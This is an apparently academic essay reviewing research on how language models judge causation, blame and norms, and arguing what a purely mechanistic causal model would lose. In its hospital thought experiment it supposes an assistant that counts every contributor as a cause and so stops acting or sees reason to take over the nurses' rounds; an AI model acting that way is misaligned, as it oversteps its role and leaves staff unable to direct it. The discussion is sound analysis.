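*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took 144 stories about causation from 20 published papers and asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is sitting on it when Billy, who is not allowed on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks. The question was whether Billy caused it to break. More than 60% of people said yes in 48 of the stories, and fewer than 40% did in 50. The researchers labelled the other 46 ambiguous.

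They then gave the stories to several language models and checked how often a model's answer fell into the same one of the three groups as people's answers. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, did best with 43.1%. Most of the others did little better than the roughly 35% they would have scored by answering no every time. These scores are out of date and don't show how well current models do.

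MoCa asked the models the question directly, so it tests their own answers, although it scores them by how closely they resemble people's. For some of the older models, the difference between giving an answer and predicting one hardly matters. The researchers measured how probable such a model made the words "yes" and "no" as a continuation of the story, which is already a kind of prediction.

The more informative part of the study asks which features of a story drive the answers. Two experts marked each story for six factors: whether its structure was conjunctive or disjunctive, whether the event was normal, whether the norm was statistical or prescriptive, whether the agent knew what was going on, whether it was an action or an omission, and whether it came early or late. The effect of a factor is then a difference between two averages:

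effect = average P(yes) in stories with the factor − average P(yes) in stories without it

People were about 25 percentage points more likely to say that an event caused the outcome if the event was abnormal. Abnormality affected the answers of one version of GPT-3.5 more than it affected people's, and it had no effect on the smallest models. People, GPT-4 and the first version of Claude also said this more often when the norm was prescriptive, while two versions of GPT-3.5 said it more often when the norm was statistical.

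The larger models mostly interpreted the stories correctly. Given a few examples, one of them labelled the causal factors correctly 85.5% of the time. When Nie and colleagues examined ten causal stories on which GPT-4's judgments differed from people's, its explanations got the facts right in all ten but gave the factors different weight than people did.

The method averages over conjunctive and disjunctive stories, which partly cancels out abnormal inflation and abnormal deflation because they go in opposite directions. Two systems could have the same figure for abnormality even if only one of them showed abnormal deflation. The stories also come from papers with different aims, so the factors don't occur in random combinations, and some of the measured effects may be due to other differences between the stories.

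### Predicting the majority's answer

BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks for language models, includes one called causal judgement. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reproduces its wording, which asks how a typical person would answer, so the task measures how well a model predicts people's answers. It also covers intention. In the paper's example, Frank wants to shoot his neighbour, but his hand slips and the bullet goes wild, bounces off a boulder and hits the neighbour anyway. The question is whether Frank shot him intentionally.

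The task has 187 stories, including the one about the red and black wires, and 141 of them ask about causation. An answer counts as correct if most participants in the original experiment gave it. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* that this treats a 51–49 split the same as a unanimous verdict. Anyone who sides with the minority on a divided story is marked wrong, which helps explain why the average person scores only 69.6%.

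Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in a harder successor, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. They reused 142 of MoCa's questions with the same stories, but explicitly told the model to give the answer that the majority would give, and let it reply "ambiguous" if it expected people to split about evenly.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, answered 45% of these questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. It got 63 of the 97 questions with a clear majority right (65%), but missed 44 of the 45 ambiguous ones. Most of its errors therefore came from predicting agreement where people were divided.

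The "ambiguous" label is unreliable because it depends on only 25 answers. If the population were split in half on a story, a sample of 25 would still show a clear majority about 23% of the time. One borderline case is the story about a motion detector that one person is enough to set off. Of the 25 people, 15 said that Billy caused it to go off, and one more would have changed the correct answer from "ambiguous" to "yes". Gemini gave the correct answer, "ambiguous", but for a poor reason. It argued that nobody could definitively say Billy caused the detector to go off, because it would have gone off without him. That is a reason to doubt that Billy was a cause, but it has little to do with whether people would disagree.

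Kazemi and colleagues noticed that Gemini's answers sometimes failed to account for norms. In their example, Zoe breaks company policy by logging in at the same time as Alice, and e-mails containing viruses disappear. They write that people tend to say that Zoe caused this and Alice did not, whereas Gemini's answer was that Alice was a cause because both logins were necessary. But the answer for Alice in their own key is also yes. Either the key contains a mistake or most of the 25 people did count her as a cause. The second possibility is plausible because supersession doesn't always lower a rating enough to make the answer no.

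Another of their examples supports the diagnosis better. John Granger refuses to join his classmates in cheating on an exam that the teacher grades on a curve. He gets the last A, and the next student gets a B and narrowly misses the average she needs for medical school. Most people said Granger did not cause this, but Gemini said he did. Overall, it gave a wrong answer to 24 of the 49 questions where most people said no, and to only 10 of the 48 where most said yes. A model that treated every contributing factor as a cause would also make more errors on the questions where most people said no, but Kazemi and colleagues didn't report how many of the 24 errors involved norms.

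Longer reasoning did not help on the causal task. On the whole task, which also has 58 questions about necessary and sufficient causes, GPT-4o scored 54.0%. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 54.0% and 54.5%. On an object-counting task, however, o3-mini scored 90% and GPT-4o scored 6.5%. Anyone can work out the answer to a counting question from the text, but reasoning about a story can't reveal exactly how 25 people responded to it. All of these models came out by early 2025, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

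### Supplying the theory

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models would do better if given the psychologists' findings. They started with 133 stories from BIG-Bench Hard, leaving out those about intention, and made 30 more by asking about a different event in the same story. GPT-4o then rewrote most of them six times in new settings, for a total of 1,093 items. The rewritten stories kept the original answers, and nobody checked whether most people would give the same answers to the new versions. Four people who answered 100 of the items gave the expected answer between 60% and 69% of the time.

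Without help, seven ordinary models scored between 58.7% and 64.9%, and the two reasoning models did worse, at 55.0% and 57.1%. Answering yes every time would have scored 53.8%.

The researchers then split the task into steps. The model lists the events in the story and marks whether each was necessary, whether it was sufficient, whether it broke a norm and whether the agent acted knowingly. A fixed rule turns these marks into a verdict. An event is a cause if it was both necessary and sufficient, and is ruled out if it contributed nothing. When the outcome required several events together, an event is a cause if it broke a norm, the agent acted knowingly or its timing makes it stand out. When several events were each enough on their own, the earliest is the cause, or the one with the most responsibility if they happened at the same time.

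The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Story and question only | With the factors marked | With the rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.7 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |

Marking the factors made little difference to most of the models, which fits MoCa's finding that models can recognize a broken norm without giving it the weight that people do. Most of the gain came from the rule. The combined system predicts people's verdicts well, but the model only supplies the facts and a short program selects the cause, so the improvement doesn't show that the model itself would select causes this way.

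The rule is also only a rough summary of the psychology. In a conjunctive structure, it depends on whether the event being judged broke a norm, not on whether another event did, so it allows for abnormal inflation but not for supersession. When two events happened together and each was enough, it appears to favour the rule-breaker, although people tend to do the opposite. It may score well partly because the researchers built the test with it in mind, checking that it gives the expected answer to every rewritten story if the factors are marked correctly.

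### Inference without norms

Other experiments test how well language models reason about causes when norms aren't involved. They use a collider, a structure in which two independent causes can each produce the same effect. In 2017 Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann taught 48 students, for example, that high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The students then rated from 0 to 100 how likely one of these conditions was, given information about the others.

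Suppose that low interest in religion and high urbanization can each cause high mobility in a society. According to probability theory, if we know that a society has high mobility, we should think high urbanization less likely when interest in religion is low than when it is high, because low interest already explains the mobility. This is called explaining away. If we know nothing about the society's mobility, learning about one cause should not change our estimate of the other. People explain away too little, and they tend to think that the presence of one cause makes the other more likely.

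Explaining away concerns whether a cause was present, while supersession concerns how much credit a cause gets when everybody already knows it was present.

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave four models the same questions as the students. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro wrongly raised their estimate of one cause when the other was present. GPT-4o's and Claude's answers each had a correlation of 0.63 with the students', compared with 0.46 and 0.37 for the other two models. The models that reasoned more correctly were also more like people overall, because people get the general pattern right and err mainly in details such as how strongly they explain away.

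A larger comparison followed with more than 20 models. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, found that most of them did not have the human biases. They explained away much more strongly than the students and treated the two causes as independent. The researchers described each model's answers with a formula for the probability of the effect:

P(E) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

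C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the corresponding cause is present and 0 if it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. If b is 0 and both strengths are 1, the effect occurs exactly when at least one of the stated causes does. If b is 0.2 and both strengths are 0.7, the effect has a 20% chance with neither cause and a 76% chance with exactly one. Most models' judgments were closer to the first case than the students' were, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's almost matched it. The students allowed more for things that the description left out.

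In this respect most of these models are more mechanical than people, since they treat the stated causal links as the only ones. But the instructions didn't say whether to consider unmentioned causes, so people and models may have interpreted the task differently. Models are also unreliable at some kinds of causal reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) presented 1,000 medical scenarios with too little information to establish a causal link, and every model tested inferred links anyway. In that study the models had to judge whether a link existed, whereas the collider tasks state the links.

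The collider tasks measure a model's own inferences rather than its predictions about people, but they don't measure causal selection, because the model never has to choose which of two present causes was *the* cause. A model could answer every question correctly and still pick out the professor as the cause.

### The models' own verdicts

Questions about responsibility come closer to causal selection. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 7,639 such questions. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on one of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose which. The platoon leader and the soldier who fires both know that workers are cleaning one of the buildings, but the general does not. The platoon leader picks that building, and the strike injures the workers. The model has to rate how responsible each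 of the three should be held, and how much each should be blamed, as high, medium, low or no.

This wording elicits the model's own verdict. The researchers compared the answers with those of two psychology experts, keeping only the questions on which the experts agreed. The best model, xAI's Grok-4.3, gave the experts' exact answer 58% of the time, and its ranking of the people within a story correlated with theirs at 0.63. A small text classifier trained on the experts' answers reached 43% on responsibility and 32% on blame. Among models with public weights, larger ones tended to do better.

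Yu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of five small models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. The probes used a model's activity just before it answered to predict facts about the story, such as whether the agent acted intentionally and whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the outcome. For these two facts, the probes were right almost 90% of the time in the larger of the five models, compared with 50% for guessing.

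A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's activity. Pushing it in the direction the probe associated with obligation tended to raise the responsibility and blame the model assigned, and pushing it the other way tended to lower them. Obligation and intention had this effect in all five models when the push came in the middle or later layers, but random pushes of the same size did not. These models therefore use something like a prescriptive norm when they judge. Two agents who contributed equally to a harm, like Jack and the Queen, could get different verdicts because only one had a duty to prevent it. The experiment tested only responsibility and blame, so it doesn't show whether obligation also changes what the models call a cause.

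How much norms influence a model may depend on how its developers train it. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) examined the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a side effect intentional more often when it is bad. In an earlier experiment, people's ratings of how intentional a side effect was averaged 7.62 for bad ones and 4.47 for good ones. Versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma trained only to predict text did not show a strong effect, but fine-tuning, a later stage of training, strengthened it in all three. Learning to predict text was therefore not enough to give these models the full human pattern, at least for judgments of intention.

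A model can also agree with people's verdicts while attributing different motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had five models play human participants reading about a doctor who either stays silent about fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In one of the two comparisons, the models' average ratings of the doctor's character across the four versions correlated with people's at 0.90 or higher. But people thought a doctor who reported the fraud was no more eager to help others than one who kept silent, and they suspected more hostility. Every model rated the reporting doctor as more eager to help, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points on a six-point scale. Since the models were supposed to answer as particular kinds of people would, they failed to predict people's responses,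 and comparing only the final verdicts would have missed this.

None of these verdicts had consequences for anyone. A better test of whether a system uses causal selection would be what it does next, such as whom it sends the reminder about the pens. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) takes a step towards this by studying decisions about allocating health care alongside judgments of responsibility. Models and people did not differ significantly on whether a patient is responsible for harmful behaviour. On responsibility for the disease and for deprivation, reasoning models stayed close to people, while other models assigned notably less responsibility. If a system's judgments matched people's but its decisions did not, its judgments would be a poor guide to whom it would hold to account.

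## What a purely mechanistic model would keep and lose

The language models in these tests learned from text full of praise, blame and excuses, so it would be surprising if none of that affected their verdicts. A system could also come to model causes more austerely, representing only what depends on what. An argument in four steps suggests that it could then no longer settle who harmed whom:

1. When people attribute a harm, they settle on particular people or events because they select among the many factors that the harm depended on.
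2. People select partly by norms.
3. A purely mechanistic model contains no norms.
4. A system that used only such a model would therefore have no reason to attribute a harm to one contributing factor rather than another.

In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe defend the first two steps, though for causes in general rather than for harm. They also explain that a system could do without selection for most purposes, because causal structure alone is enough to predict what will happen, work out the effects of interfering, and answer any question about how things might have gone. The third step is true by definition. The fourth is an inference from the other three that Hitchcock and Knobe don't draw.

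Fearnley's *Norms and Causation in Artificial Morality* (2023) comes close to making this argument about AI systems that make moral decisions, such as software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Such software gave poor defendants high risk scores because low income correlates with reoffending, which is a reason to build these systems on causal models instead. But a causal model can count too many things as causes. Any model with a variable for the singer Bono counts him as a cause of the death of Fearnley's flowers, as the Queen counts as a cause in the houseplant case. If a patient dies for lack of a medicine, the night porter who didn't administer it becomes a cause in the same way.

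Fearnley's remedy is to put only abnormal events into the model. The gardener's failure to water the flowers goes in because it broke an agreement, and Bono's stays out. This gives the right verdicts but makes the model worse at prediction. A model of a forest fire that leaves out the oxygen can't predict that smothering the fire will put it out. Woodward separates leaving out far-fetched possibilities from selecting causes among factors that everybody agrees belong in the model. The assistant's taking a pen belongs in the model. If we left it out because she had permission, the model would wrongly predict a shortage on a day when she stayed at home.

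### Verdicts that need no norms

The first step is too strong, because some causal questions have definite answers without any selection. In the case of Suzy and Billy, a model that tracks the rocks is enough to show whose throw broke the bottle. Woodward gives other examples of causal knowledge that doesn't depend on what is normal, such as Coulomb's law. It relates the force between two electric charges to their size and distance, and it holds however often such charges occur at that distance. A mechanistic system would also keep its knowledge of which poisons kill, who drank one, and what would have saved them.

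It is less clear how a purely mechanistic model would handle cases like the king's assassin, whose backup would have poisoned the coffee anyway. Hitchcock and Knobe describe a family of theories that replace the abnormal features of a situation with normal ones and then check whether the outcome depends on the suspected cause. On these theories, the assassin is a cause because, without a backup, the king would have lived if the assassin had not acted. If such a theory is right, even this verdict depends on a notion of what is normal. But we can reach it more simply by holding fixed the fact that the backup did not act. This method can't distinguish the case of the two people who broke the window together from that of the bodyguard with the unneeded antidote.

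The second step also needs a qualification. When nobody broke a rule, many of Reuter and colleagues' participants named only the person who logged in last. The order of events is a mechanical fact, so a mechanistic model would include it, and a system could use it to pick out whoever acted last. But nothing in the model would favour the last event over the first, so that preference would have to come from somewhere else. A system with that preference would also often choose differently from people, who mostly ignored the order once somebody had broken a rule.

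Even with these exceptions, the main problem remains. A mechanistic model can exclude people who contributed nothing, but it doesn't rank those who did. On McDonald's view, the model would leave out no facts about causation, only a reason for us to care more about the alternative in which the professor leaves the pens alone.

### The pen story without the rule

Icard and colleagues' formula can show how much of the difference between the professor and the assistant comes from the rule. In a conjunctive structure, the strength of a factor C is 1 − P(C)(1 − P(A)), where A is the other factor. With the rule, the example probabilities were 0.2 for the professor's act and 0.9 for the assistant's, and the strengths were 0.98 and 0.28. Now suppose that the system knows only how often people take pens. Both groups usually do, so both probabilities are 0.9:

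strength of each = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.91

The tie is no accident of these numbers. If we subtract the formula for A from the formula for C, most terms cancel:

strength of C − strength of A = P(A) − P(C)

One factor therefore leads the other by the difference between their probabilities. Without the rule, the professor's lead falls from 0.7 to 0.

Frequencies can break the tie, but they may favour the wrong person. In Roxborough and Cumby's version of the story, the assistants rarely take pens and the professors often do. If we set the assistant's probability to 0.2 and the professor's to 0.9, the assistant's strength is 0.98 and the professor's is 0.28. A system with frequencies but no rules would therefore select the assistant, who was allowed to take a pen, whereas the students in that experiment leaned towards the professor.

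Better prediction would weaken the statistical half of normality as well. Suppose the system knew that Professor Smith's own pen had run out that morning, that the assistant had a form to fill in, and every other relevant fact. It could then predict both acts with certainty. Both probabilities would be 1, and so would both strengths:

strength of each = 1 − 1 × (1 − 1) = 1

Icard and colleagues note that a factor in a conjunctive structure always has the maximum strength if the other factor is certain. The less probable factor's lead shrinks gradually as knowledge improves, and is only 0.04 when the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99. Quillien and Lucas's model has the same problem, because it measures a correlation, and events that are present in every imagined version of the story don't correlate with anything.

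People seem not to treat factors that are always present as causes. Woodward cites a 1991 experiment by Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick in which participants didn't consider such a factor, like the oxygen in the air, a cause. To a perfect predictor, every event would be as inevitable as the presence of oxygen, so no event would stand out, whether the predictor called everything a cause or nothing.

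A system can avoid this result by keeping coarser descriptions alongside its detailed ones. Even with perfect knowledge of one Monday, it can work out that professors take a pen on, say, six visits in ten. Such averages would be useful because it can't know everything about next Monday. But an average requires a reference class, the group of cases with which we compare an event. McDonald points out that the same event can be normal relative to one class and abnormal relative to another. Smith is a professor, a person with an empty pen and somebody who walks past the desk every day, and these groups take pens at different rates. The model contains all the rates, but nothing in it determines which one matters. People seem to favor the individual's habits, which mattered to Sytsma and colleagues' participants while the group's did not.

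### Predicting norms and following them

A defender of the mechanistic system can fairly reply that norms are also facts about people. A complete model of the department would include the receptionist's e-mails, the staff's beliefs about who may take pens, and their annoyance with Professor Smith. The system could then predict that people will say he caused the problem and explain why they say it.

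A system with a purely mechanistic model could represent people's norms as facts about what they believe, and so make sense of their accusations, but it would not necessarily make the same accusations. An anthropologist may predict perfectly which foods a community considers unclean and still eat them. Similarly, the system would need some further reason to judge by the norms it represents.

AI systems already show gaps between the values they state and what they do. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models for advice on dilemmas. Each model first rated how far the advice should encourage each of ten values, such as security and benevolence, and later wrote the advice. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between the ratings and the advice, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.48, while random ratings would have scored about 0.30. When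 the models reasoned step by step before writing, three of the four scored lower, with GPT-4o falling from 0.45 to 0.42, while Gemini 3 Flash rose from 0.48 to 0.50. Another language model judged which values the advice expressed, and it agreed only moderately well with human annotators, so part of the gap may be measurement error. The models' stated values clearly had some influence on their advice, but would not reliably predict it.

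Evidence from inside the models gives more support to the idea that norms guide them. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied 14 models with public weights. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed in a moral standard and others in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of reasoning. They then identified the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, that most influenced each model's moral verdicts. These heads mattered just as much for the other kinds of norm, and removing them reduced a model's preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter for moral and non-moral norms alike.

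These models also represented which kind of standard applied to a phrase. When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the models favoured the same standard as human annotators for 81 to 92% of the prompts. Yet when the researchers removed the information that distinguishes moral standards from the others, the preference for the morally better phrase fell by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models. Recognizing a norm as moral therefore contributed little to this preference, which came mostly from mechanisms that evaluate conduct in general.

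So the third step of the argument doesn't describe these language models, which represent more than what depends on what. But the heads also responded when something good or bad happened to a person and nobody's conduct was in question, so they track something broader than norms. The experiment also didn't have the models choose between two causes.

### Selecting by a goal

Another reply is that any system that acts has to select among causes. If its goal is for the receptionist to have pens, it must decide whom to write to. On Woodward's view, that decision has a correct answer once somebody has set the goal.

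The difficulty is that the system's goal determines which cause it selects. Suppose its only goal is to keep pens on the desk, regardless of the rule. Stopping either person would work. The receptionist has already e-mailed the faculty several times without success, which suggests that the assistant will be easier to persuade. The system should therefore ask the assistant to stop, even though the assistant did nothing wrong.

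Hitchcock and Knobe's moral reason for stopping the professor rather than the administrative assistant applies only to a system that counts breaking the rule as bad. Their reason for restoring a machine to its original design would also lose force. They warn that moving the black wire instead of the red one may cause new problems, because the black wire may not carry the same current, and an electrician would have to understand how the machine works to know whether it does. A system with a complete model of the machine already has that understanding and can rewire it safely.

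### Adding a theory of duty

An egalitarian might be content to use a separate theory to decide which contributors are responsible. Beckers develops such a theory with causal models in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*. On this theory, an agent is responsible for an outcome if the agent's action caused it and the agent was aware, in some form, of the action's possible moral consequences.

The awareness condition shortens the list of candidate causes considerably. A mechanistic model can represent what people know, so it can rule out the Queen and, presumably, Bono. The condition helps less with the pens. If the professor and the assistant could both see that few pens were left, they were equally aware of what might happen and differed only in what the rule allowed them to do. The model would also need a list of duties covering who may take what, who has promised what, and who must look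 after whom.

The reply succeeds with such a list. A system could keep a mechanistic model of causes, add a theory of duty, and pick out the professor and Jack as causes, as people do. The fourth step of the argument therefore applies only to systems that have nothing but the mechanistic model. But the theory of duty has to refer to things in the causal model, such as professors, promises and taking a pen. If the system later adopts a model that describes the world in other terms, it must work out what its duties refer to in that model.

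### When the concepts change

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, named this problem. An ontology, in this sense, is the set of states and objects in an agent's model of the world. If programmers define the agent's goal in terms of one ontology and the agent replaces it with a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. In one example, an agent that understands classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. It can't pursue its goal until it works out what the goal means in the new terms.

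De Blanc's proposal is to translate. Let O₀ be the old ontology, O₁ the new one, and U the function that assigns a value to each state of O₀. The agent looks for a map φ from the states of O₁ to those of O₀, and values a new state s by looking up its old counterpart:

new value of s = U(φ(s))

Since φ may link a new state to several old ones with different probabilities, the agent averages over them. To choose φ, the agent also looks for a map in the other direction and adjusts both maps until each model can replace the other as well as possible. Translating a state, predicting the effect of an action and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting the effect directly, and the two models should lead the agent to expect the same observations.

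De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, a search program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for a certain class of models and becomes impractical for large ones.

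The pen story is harder to translate than the corridor, where the agent could see which end it was at. De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of the states. If the model tracks only the number of pens left, the state in which only the professor has a pen behaves identically to the state in which only the assistant has one, and a translation could swap them as easily as match them. A goal that counted against the professor having a pen might then count against the assistant having one. A richer model would prevent this by including the receptionist's annoyed e-mail, which is sent in only one of the two cases. So norms are more likely to survive translation if they affect how people behave.

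*Natural Latents* (2025) gives general conditions under which a concept carries over from one ontology to another. In the exact case with two sets of observations, each set alone must determine the concept's value, and the two sets must be independent given that value. The temperature of still water comes close. A thermometer gives the same reading at either end of a bath, and once we know that reading, the water's motion at one end gives almost no information about its motion at the other. The department's rule might qualify too, since somebody who read only the e-mails and somebody who only listened in the corridor would infer the same rule. A contested norm would not, because an observer who talked only to people who approve of euthanasia would infer a different rule from one who talked only to people who oppose it. Even if a concept translated perfectly, the system would still need a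 reason to be guided by it.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems change the world to which their values apply. When AI systems trade in markets, for example, the meaning of fairness shifts, so a definition fixed earlier will fit badly. The argument is conceptual, but it applies well to the norms behind harm judgments. People have firm expectations about what a gardener owes a client and much vaguer ones about what an AI assistant owes a user.

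Experiments have so far tested easier kinds of change. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as climate change during the later stages of training. The models acquired most of their stances early, while learning from example answers, and later training on people's preferences between answers changed them little. In Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. The wording kept changing, but honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in all six models' prompts, even in a run with more than 100 revisions. Stroganov measured the prompts' content, not the models' behavior, and the underlying models stayed the same. Neither study gave a model new concepts for describing the world and then checked whether its values still applied, so neither shows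 how a model would handle an ontological crisis.

### An assistant told not to harm anyone

Suppose a hospital instructs an AI assistant not to harm anyone. Every morning at eight, the assistant reminds a patient, Ms Lee, to take a tablet. Nurses may give her the tablet earlier if they record it, and then the assistant sends no reminder. One morning a nurse gives her the tablet at seven and doesn't record it. The assistant sends its reminder at eight, Ms Lee takes a second tablet, and the two together make her ill. Assume the assistant's model of the world has become much more detailed since its developers trained it. Its judgment of who harmed Ms Lee could then turn out in three ways.

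**Selection persists.** The assistant concludes, as most people would, that the nurse harmed the patient. It goes on sending reminders and asks the ward to make sure nurses record early doses. People's way of selecting causes would also apply to the assistant itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged an AI system made up of a language model and a tool that acts on its output, and they considered the tool more of a cause than the model. An assistant that shared this habit would hold the part that sends reminders more responsible than the part that words them.

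**Every contributor counts.** The assistant concludes that the nurse, Ms Lee, the prescribing doctor, the tablet factory and the assistant itself all harmed her. The same standard applies to its next decision, where sending a reminder may contribute to a double dose and not sending one may contribute to a missed dose. If omissions count as much as acts, each of its options could harm somebody, so the instruction not to harm anyone no longer helps it choose. It might stop acting or choose based on some other goal. If its developers had told it to minimize harm, it would still have a clear aim, but a very broad one. It would hold itself responsible for every harm it could have prevented, and might see good reason to take over the nurses' rounds.

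A purely mechanistic model selects causes by different norms than people do. Suppose that the nurse fails to record early doses on 90% of mornings, and that Ms Lee follows her reminder on only 20%. An assistant that selects by frequency alone gives Ms Lee's act a causal strength of 0.98 and the nurse's act 0.28, and concludes that Ms Lee harmed herself. If the assistant instead treats its own timetable as the norm, as it might, it names the nurse, as most people do, but for giving the tablet at the wrong time rather than for failing to record it.

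This last error would be the hardest to notice, because the verdict sounds right. The assistant in the second case would at least give strange answers from the start.

### Evidence that would tell the outcomes apart

The experiments on people suggest how to test such an assistant, which is to change one feature of the story and see whether the verdict changes with it. The outcomes predict different results:

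| Test | Selection persists | Every contributor counts | Selection by frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ward stops requiring nurses to record early doses | The nurse becomes less of a cause | No change | No change |
| Ms Lee starts to follow nearly every reminder | Little change | No change | Ms Lee becomes less of a cause |
| The assistant may change one thing | It asks for proper records | It has no favourite among equally effective changes | It tries to change what Ms Lee does |

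The questions must ask for the assistant's own verdict, not its prediction of other people's verdicts. The last row matters most because a difference in the assistant's actions would be hard to dismiss as a choice of words.

A tester would have to repeat each story in several wordings. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked language models to reason within a single school of ethics, turned the answers into logical statements, and looked for contradictions. The models were not reliably consistent with their earlier answers. If an assistant names the nurse as the cause in one wording and Ms Lee in another, it may have no stable way of selecting causes, a possibility the three outcomes leave out.

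Testing a model's internal components could help separate following a norm from predicting one. A researcher could adapt Liga and colleagues' method by writing pairs of stories that differ only in whether the nurse had permission, then removing the components that respond to the difference. If the model stopped singling out the nurse but still correctly predicted that other people would, the norm had been guiding its own judgment. Liga and colleagues found that components look more specialized than they are when researchers test them on the same examples used to find them, or use control sentences of a different form. The stories would therefore need matched controls.

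To find out whether selection survives a change of concepts, the researcher would have to run all of these tests on a system before and after the change. The stories should include some in which the likely norms conflict. For example, a nurse who gives the tablet at seven and records it properly has followed the ward's rules. If Ms Lee falls ill that morning because she takes a second tablet without any reminder, few people would say that the nurse harmed her, but an assistant that judged by its own timetable would.
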